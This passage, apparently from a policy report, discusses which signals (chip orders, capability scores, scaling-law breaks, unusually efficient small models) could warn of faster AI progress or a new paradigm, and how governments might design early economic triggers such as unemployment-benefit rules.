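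Planners need to distinguish a change in the speed of current progress from the arrival of a new method. For current progress, the best signals are the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the supply of chips and electricity, and the share of AI research that AI does. Chip orders and power connections can give a year or two of warning, because companies arrange them before they train larger models. But they also respond to interest rates and share prices, so perhaps half of the changes in speed they suggest would not be real. The capability score measures progress more directly but rises unevenly. If quarterly gains keep the same average and spread as in the seven quarters to June 2026, about one quarter in 15 would show a gain below one point even though the trend had not slowed. Waiting for a second such quarter avoids most of these false alarms but delays the response by three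 months.

A break in scaling laws is an obvious but imperfect sign of a new paradigm. Sarma and colleagues rate the continuation of these laws as only a medium-strength signal for forecasting AGI, partly because a new architecture or training method could break them. That sensitivity makes the laws useful for detecting a new paradigm. But Chinchilla scaling broke the earlier law without a new architecture, and reasoning models arrived without any change in loss. A break is more convincing if it appears at several model sizes, on unchanged data and tests.

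A small system that matches large ones could give an earlier warning, perhaps one to three years before full use if the method runs on existing chips. Such systems would also cause many false alarms. In January 2025, investors reacted to a cheap reasoning model from DeepSeek by cutting almost $600 billion from Nvidia's market value in a day, yet spending on chips kept rising. A small model can score well because it learned from a larger model's outputs or because test questions leaked into its training data. And if ordinary progress makes algorithms three times as efficient each year, developers can match an old record with a tenth of the computing after about two years, and with a hundredth after about four. A system would be surprising if it matched last year's best model with a hundredth of the computing, on private tests and without copying.

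If Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, even this signal could come very late, and planners would have to rely on tests of how quickly experimental systems learn unfamiliar tasks.

| Signal | What it suggests | Likely warning before large economic effects | How often it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for chips and power surge or fall | Current progress will speed up or slow | One to two years | About half the time |
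| Record capability score barely rises for two quarters | Current progress is stalling | A year or more | Occasionally |
| AI does more than half of AI research | Current progress will speed up | A few months to two years | Often, because companies measure it differently |
| A system matches last year's best with a hundredth of the computing | A new paradigm | One to three years on existing chips | Most of the time |
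| Results beat the fitted scaling law at several sizes | A new paradigm | About a year | About half the time |
| Several leading developers move their main training runs to a new method | A new paradigm | Under a year | Rarely |

These judgements are rough, but simple arithmetic shows why most early alarms will be false. Suppose a shift has a 5 percent chance each year, and a signal detects 80 percent of shifts but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that a shift has happened is only 30 percent. If two independent signals of this quality sound together, the chance rises to 77 percent, but requiring both would miss more than a third of shifts. It therefore makes sense to start a cheap review after one signal and save expensive action for two. The signals must be independent, so two benchmarks with the same leaked questions count as one.

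Economic data arrive last and can conflict. The technology publisher O'Reilly collected examples for a 2026 scenario exercise on AI and jobs. One firm counted nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025 in which AI was a significant factor, and a study found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20 percent from its peak. But a study of 25,000 Danish workers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Official US data were so coarse that one researcher was phoning state unemployment offices to get better figures.

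### Objections

Scenarios without probabilities are not enough to decide how much to spend. A ministry that has identified a useful programme still has to decide whether to give it $1 billion or $10 billion. It can settle some of these choices by working out how likely a shift must be for the extra spending to break even, then comparing that probability with the range of estimates. Suppose a further $10 billion would save $60 billion if a shift occurs by 2036. It is worth spending if the chance of a shift is above one in six, and even the lowest estimate is 25 percent. If it would save only $30 billion, the chance has to be above one in three, which falls inside the range, so the ministry has to choose a probability and defend it. Robust decision making reduces the number of decisions that depend on a disputed probability, but some will remain.

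Plenty of evidence supports the complaint that triggers act too late. A US programme from 1970 extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that its triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states took months to carry out such extensions because their computer systems were old.

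A trigger based on how fast unemployment is rising would act sooner than one based on its level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a point above its low of the previous year. If unemployment starts at 4 percent and climbs by 0.2 points a month, payments would begin in the fourth month under this rule, but only after two and a half years with a trigger at 10 percent. The faster rule can give false alarms, as it did in mid-2024, when it signalled a recession that did not come. For income support, a false alarm means some unnecessary payments, which is usually better than leaving families without money for months. In the ministry's table, retraining would have the smaller maximum regret only if delays added more than $70 billion to the cost of automatic support in the case of a shift next year.

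Preparing for everything would be very expensive. Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument for caution can justify almost any amount of spending if the imagined disaster is bad enough. Money spent on remote possibilities can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from new competitors. These losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that never happened.

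It is best to start with preparations that would be useful even without a shift. The United States has had four recessions since 1990, and a modern system for paying unemployment benefits would have helped in all of them. If the savings in ordinary recessions covered the $5 billion set-up cost in the ministry's table, automatic support would cost no more than waiting even if no shift came by 2036. Better labour statistics and officials who can test AI systems would also be useful in many scenarios.

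General resilience has limits. A good payment system cannot replace the tax revenue lost if income moves from workers to the owners of machines, and it cannot retrain workers. Governments need separate plans for those problems, but drafting a tax reform or testing a training course on a few thousand people costs far less than a national programme. Some measures have to start early at full size. Anthropic puts its investment accounts in the lowest tier because they need years to grow. At a 5 percent annual return after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 in ten years but only about $1,100 in two, so the accounts would do little for someone who lost a job soon after a shift next year.
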